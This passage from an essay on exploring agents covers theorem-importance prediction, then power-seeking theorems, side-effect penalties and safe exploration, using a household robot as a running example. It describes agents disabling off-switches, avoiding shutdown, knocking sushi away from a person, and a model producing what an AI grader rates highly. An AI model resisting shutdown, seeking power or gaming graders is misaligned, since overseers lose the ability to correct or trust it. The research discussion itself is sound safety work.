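| Full profile | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Profile and language model together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

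No single feature did as well as the full profile. Proof length, for example, can mislead, because a routine calculation can be long while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. When the language model could also read the proofs, it matched the profile on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on the curated lists to knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey. The model dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show what the best current models could do.

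Adding later usage to the profile changed the scores by at most 0.003, so an agent doesn't need to wait to see how others use a theorem before predicting whether people will single it out.

The three groups also agreed closely. Gangloff fitted a set of shared weights $w_0$ and measured how much of each group's signal they preserved:

$$s_c = \frac{A_c(w_0) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{A_c(w_c) - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

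Here $A_c(w)$ is the score for predicting group c with weights w. For main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the group's own weights scored 0.783, so the share is 0.258/0.283, or 91%. The share is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, and to those whose proofs rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields.

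Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors did differ in taste, and these differences were small but stable from one half of an author's papers to the other. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could start from the shared weights and adjust them slightly for the person or community it works for.

### Shared taste or shared training?

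A ranking that scores 0.83 would help an agent cut down a long list of theorems but wouldn't pick out the best ones by itself. If 100 theorems out of 10,000 are worth singling out, each of them would have, on average, about 1,700 ordinary theorems ranked above it.

Being singled out is also only a proxy for being interesting. A contributor might list a theorem because it helps with teaching or because the library's conventions call for it, and the records don't include reasons. The groups may agree because they learned what to admire from the same teachers and textbooks.

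To test this, Gangloff applied Mathlib's shared weights to two other libraries, built by other communities on different logical systems. In one of them, set.mm, the weights identified members of the "100 theorems" almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.77 against 0.78). This test isn't fully independent, because the same list was among those used to fit the weights in Mathlib. The weights also worked for theorems named after people. But they scored 0.42, worse than guessing, on results with other names, which in set.mm are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, so people name these laws for reasons the weights don't capture.

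A language model might recognise an important theorem because it has read about it, but this is a smaller worry. Gangloff also tested whether results stated in a paper's introduction could be identified in papers posted after the models were released. The language model and the profile both did better on these papers than on older ones, though part of the gain came from gaps in the older files.

Predicting which results others would later cite was harder. Within a paper, the profile scored 0.57, the language model 0.59 and the two together 0.60. A predictor based on whether the result appeared in the introduction and whether it was called a theorem or a lemma scored 0.63.

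For an agent preparing for unknown tasks, a theorem's usefulness matters more than whether people admire it. In the table, how much later proofs used a theorem only weakly predicted whether people had singled it out. Many of the results that other proofs depend on may be plain lemmas that nobody lists. An agent that learned only the admired theorems could lack the lemmas it needs to prove new ones.

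Later use scored 0.68 for predicting which definitions people would mark as important, while features available at the start scored only 0.61 and the language model scored 0.55. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for their content, but definitions for what they make possible. The household robot's skills seem more like definitions, because gripping a small object isn't impressive but many later tasks depend on it.

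The profile also did poorly at choosing between close variants. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of theorems that people had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the profile ranked the original first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing, and this advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. Trivia often consists of close variants, such as one more switch pattern. OMNI's language models handled simple cases of this, but choosing the best form of a new idea is harder.

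### Models that choose their own problems

Solving a problem and choosing one are different abilities. Gangloff notes that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. In both cases the goal was fixed in advance.

Mathematicians also explore without a fixed goal by choosing which questions to ask and which definitions to write down. Gangloff argues that models don't yet explore this way.

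Systems like OMNI-EPIC nevertheless rely on language models both to propose tasks and to judge whether they are interesting. If a model favoured ideas like its own, it could approve many mediocre ones, and measuring progress with a similar model might not reveal this.

Training a system to satisfy such a judge could make matters worse. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but Zhang and colleagues warned of a similar problem in 2023. They thought a model's judgement of what is interesting would probably become unreliable once a task generator learned to satisfy it. They suggested continuing to collect human ratings of the proposed tasks and retraining the judge on them. The household robot would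 then need someone to rate its tasks during the week its owner is away.

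## Does readiness for any goal make an agent less safe?

If nobody rates its tasks, an agent could put off choosing a goal and try to stay able to pursue whichever one it gets later. Some safety methods rely on this seemingly cautious approach, but rewarding an agent for keeping its options open also gives it a reason to resist anyone who might limit them, for instance by switching it off.

### Empowerment

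For a horizon of n steps, starting from state s, an agent's empowerment, or influence over what it will later observe, is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits an observer learns about the agent's actions from seeing the state after n steps. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

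Suppose the household robot takes one action per second and looks 20 seconds ahead. In front of the static, nothing it does affects what it sees, so its empowerment is zero. In a kitchen with 1,000 states it is at most about 10 bits. At the panel, the robot can set any of the 2²⁰ patterns in 20 flips, which gives it 20 bits. So a robot that maximises empowerment ignores the screen but stays at the panel. (In the alarm example, the same preference for control led the agent to pick the display over the report.)

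People may care about something similar. Du (2023), in *Human-Centric Reward Design*, compared how children, adults and trained agents explored *Crafter*. Among the children, the share of remarks about goals correlated more strongly with empowerment than with entropy or information gain. But the correlation with empowerment explained only 28% of the variation, and Du found no significant relationship among the adults.

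Counting final states is also a crude way to measure control. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give an example in which an agent has the same empowerment in two positions, although in one of them it has more say over what happens along the way. In another example, the answer depends on whether n is odd or even. They propose measuring power by how well the agent could do, on average, if it acted optimally for a reward function R drawn at random:

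$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can't change it, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, and the agent hardly discounts the future, an agent that can choose among k states to stay in has a power of k/(k+1). A robot that is switched off for good has one state and a power of 0.5. With a thousand dishes to choose from, its power is 0.999, and with a million switch patterns it is 0.999999. The panel therefore gives the robot barely more power than the kitchen, and both give it far more than being off.

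### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Turner and colleagues then asked what an agent with a single reward function does when nobody rewards it for power. Suppose a robot stands at a fork, with permanent shutdown on the left and three rooms on the right, in any of which it can stay. Any four different reward values can be assigned to these four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them. A robot that maximises its average reward over unlimited time therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18.

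The proof of the general theorem swaps rewards in this way. If the end states on one side of a fork include a copy of those on the other side, then each reward function that favours the smaller side has a partner, with some of its rewards swapped, that favours the larger side. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger side as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If the agent discounts later rewards, the two sides must also match step for step, which few environments do exactly.

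An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small example world, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often because the first is a detour for most reward functions.

"Most" here gives equal weight to every way of rearranging the rewards, which is the kind of uninformative prior under which switch patterns outnumber dishes. But designers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may be hard to write down a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

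### Does the theorem apply to trained agents?

The theorem applies to optimal policies in worlds the agent can see completely, but real agents rarely act optimally or see everything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward, can redirect it towards other outcomes. They showed that retargetability is enough to produce the tendency to seek power, and that many kinds of procedure are retargetable, including some that learn from experience.

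*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) examines an agent that first faces a choice about shutdown after training. Many reward functions would explain its training equally well. If one of them favours shutdown, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The resulting reward function fits the training just as well but favours staying on. The argument assumes that the trained agent has learned to pursue one of these reward functions.

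That assumption is disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which draws on the theorems, notes Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimise reward, and applies his caution to its own conclusions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences, formal or informal, establishes a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, so the idea predicts little about what the agent will do. It predicts more when the agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

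The dispute over whether a typical goal would lead an agent to avoid shutdown matters less when the agent is rewarded for empowerment or readiness, because shutdown directly lowers its reward.

### Using random goals to restrain an agent

The same measurements can also make an agent more careful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the problem that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, by which time the agent may have broken something. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

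$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could get from auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, worth 10, 8 and 2 if the robot does nothing and 6, 9 and 2 if it knocks over a vase. The sizes of the changes add up to 5, which is a quarter of the do-nothing total of 20. Multiplying that quarter by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.17 for knocking over the vase.

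The penalty counts gains in attainable reward as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off could make much more reward attainable by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not apply to that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with auxiliary rewards drawn at random. The table shows which agents did what the designers wanted:

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Doesn't put a rescued vase back in danger | Doesn't interfere with a moving pallet |
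|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All of these agents except the one with no penalty had perfect models of their worlds and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model still disabled its off-switch at normal settings. It is surprising that random rewards worked at all, and that five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of different goals rise and fall together, since broken equipment hinders almost any goal in a factory.

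Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent had to build or remove patterns of cells, while the designers secretly cared about green cells that its reward ignored. For the auxiliary reward, they trained a network to compress images from random exploration into one number. The table compares the agent with an ordinary one:

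| Task | Disturbance of green cells | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

The benefit varied a good deal from task to task. With a random projection of the image in place of the trained network, the penalty reduced side effects only slightly on three tasks but by 48% on the one with random new cells. A large λ stopped the agent from moving at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs, which yields guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

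This penalty is small for actions that are easy to reverse, so it would hardly discourage the household robot from playing with the switches. It could discourage the robot from cooking, because breaking an egg can't be undone.

### Taking the sushi away

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, come closest to the robot's own problem. Their agent has a current task and expects an unknown one afterwards, in the same world and starting from wherever the first task left things. Side effects matter because they can spoil the second task. The agent therefore earns an extra reward

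$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps it would take to get there from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1−γ before that, and β sets how much the future counts. Krakovna and colleagues made every state an equally likely goal.

This reward can make the agent interfere with people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it, so the agent takes a detour to knock the dish off the belt.

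To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that both could complete it. If the real agent would need $n$ steps and the imaginary one $n'$, the credit is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. Nobody could use the sushi later if the agent had done nothing, so saving it earns no credit. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness.

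| Extra reward | Interferes with sushi | Breaks a vase | Traps a box | Boxes trapped while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reward fails in the last two worlds because doing the task makes it impossible to return to the start, and after that the agent has none of this reward left to lose. When a small neural network estimated the future-task reward, the baseline still cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, but the agent caused some side effects in every world.

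The designer still has to pick the baseline, and each choice has problems. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the baseline is reset at every step to what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on, it includes the broken vase as soon as the door is open, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Comparing against what would have happened if the robot had never acted fixes this, but it also led agents in the grid worlds to put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt.

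The choice of future tasks matters at least as much. Krakovna and colleagues considered a world with two states, where doing nothing moves the agent permanently from the first to the second. They showed that the agent interferes with this change whenever F(1) > (1−γ)F(2), where F is the probability that a state is the next goal and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the agent lets the change happen only if the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

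If every state of the robot's house were equally likely to be a future goal, the robot would protect the wrong things. Jamming a switch that does nothing would put half of the house's states out of reach. If a whole egg appears in 100 of the kitchen's 1,000 states, breaking the only egg would put a tenth of the house's states out of reach. Ignoring how long each goal takes, the robot would be five times as careful with the switch as with the egg. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn how likely each future task is.

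### Keeping a person's options open

Another response to the sushi problem is to count the person's options instead of the agent's. Turner and colleagues mention game experiments in which an agent that minimised a player's empowerment became an opponent, while one that maximised it became helpful.

Du proposes human empowerment as an aim for assistants that don't know what a person is trying to do. In one example, a robot controls four doors. If it guesses which door the person needs, it may guess wrong. If it maximises her empowerment instead, it opens two doors and leaves the others shut, because one is too small for her and the other leads to a place she can already reach. She can now stay or go to either of two places, so her empowerment rises from 0 to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Du also tested the idea in a game where an assistant helps simulated pilots land a craft. The assistant improved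 the landing rate for every type of pilot except one whose reactions lagged, for whom it made no difference.

This removes the agent's incentive to protect its own options at the person's expense. But it still counts all options equally, so a robot could raise its owner's empowerment by 20 bits by carrying the switch panel to her chair.

### Curiosity as a means or an end

An agent could also be unsafe because it values exploration for its own sake. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an agent can instead explore because it expects the results to help with something else.

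Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, agrees that this is possible for a capable agent. A chess program doesn't need a built-in drive to protect its queen if it can learn what tends to happen after losing it. But he expects designers to write a curiosity drive into the reward, because early training seems to need one. He thinks this drive hurts alignment, since the agent might put satisfying its curiosity ahead of things people care about. Designers could perhaps remove the drive once the agent is intelligent enough to see for itself when exploring is useful.

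*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) makes the difference precise by defining the value of information as the extra reward an ideal learner can expect because of what it has learned so far. Watching static has no value in this sense, however unpredictable it is. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that gives 21 units of food per turn. Moving to a nearby bush uses 5 units, and there is a 10% chance that the bush is better. If a good bush gives 50 units per turn, a bad one gives nothing, and going back also takes a turn and 5 units, the trip is worthwhile only if the caterpillar has at least 25 turns left. With less time, an ideal learner stays on the weed without checking the bush.

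The caterpillar can do this calculation because it knows that it is looking for food, but the robot would need a reward prior.

### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

If designers do add curiosity, they can limit its influence on what the agent finally does. Lidayan and colleagues score the agent's whole history h with a potential φ, and pay it for changes in the score:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

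Suppose φ is the number of different levers an agent has tried and γ is 0.9. The first lever earns 0.9 × 1 − 0, or 0.9. If the agent then pulls the same lever forever, it loses 0.1 at every step. Those losses add up to 0.9 after discounting, so the total is zero. If it tries a second lever first, it earns another 0.8 but loses 0.2 at every later step, and the discounted total is still zero. Trying more levers changes when the agent gets these rewards but not their discounted total.

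Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning method under the added reward is also best without it. For ordinary training, where an algorithm searches for a policy and the added reward keeps changing, they also require that the potential have an upper limit and never fall. The agent can then gain only a limited amount from raising the potential, so the distortion approaches zero over time.

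One test used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The agent with the lever-counting potential explored more than an agent with no added reward and still settled on the right lever. An agent with a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the right lever and others, because switching earned more reward than staying. In another test, a car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the car was rewarded directly for being far from the bottom, it learned to stay on the slopes and avoid the finish. A potential based on the furthest distance it had reached helped it learn to finish sooner.

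With this safeguard, if the household robot has no task reward and φ has a limit, it earns the same total reward however it spends an endless future, so flipping switches is as good as cooking. A curiosity reward that never changes the best behaviour therefore can't determine what the best behaviour is when there is no task, though an actual learner might still pursue the early rewards for a while.

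### Exploration that destroys the agent

Shaping also doesn't make the exploring itself safe, because the agent can ruin something before its behavior settles. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how serious this problem is for an agent that must eventually act optimally in every world a computer could simulate. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap still counts as acting optimally if nothing it could do would help.

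Such an agent has to keep trying everything, including every finite sequence of actions. Suppose it has jumped off the roof three times and decides never to do so again. Another possible world would have looked exactly the same until now, but a fourth jump there would bring the highest reward forever. An agent that never jumps again would fall short in that world, and it can't tell from its experience which world it is in.

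If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.00004, and it will make infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent would mean losing much of its ability to do anything. The general theorem assumes that no agent in the real world can get almost the highest reward forever. They add that the same result holds for the existing agents of this kind even without that assumption. One of them is Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as more inclined to explore the more it expects to learn.

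An agent can avoid this danger by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives nothing forever. At the beginning, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.59, so the agent should try it. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of trying again is below 0.46, so a sensible agent stops. It may miss a large reward, but people accept the same uncertainty when they choose not to jump off roofs.

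Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot. The rest of the time, it acts on what it knows. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. In a simple world with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that try everything.

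The theorem concerns unlimited time, and the robot can't try everything in a week. It could still start a fire in that time, and a novelty bonus would reward it for the first fire because that would be new. A mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but does have to avoid whatever the designer is worried about, so an owner who cooks well but leaves pans unattended would be a poor choice.
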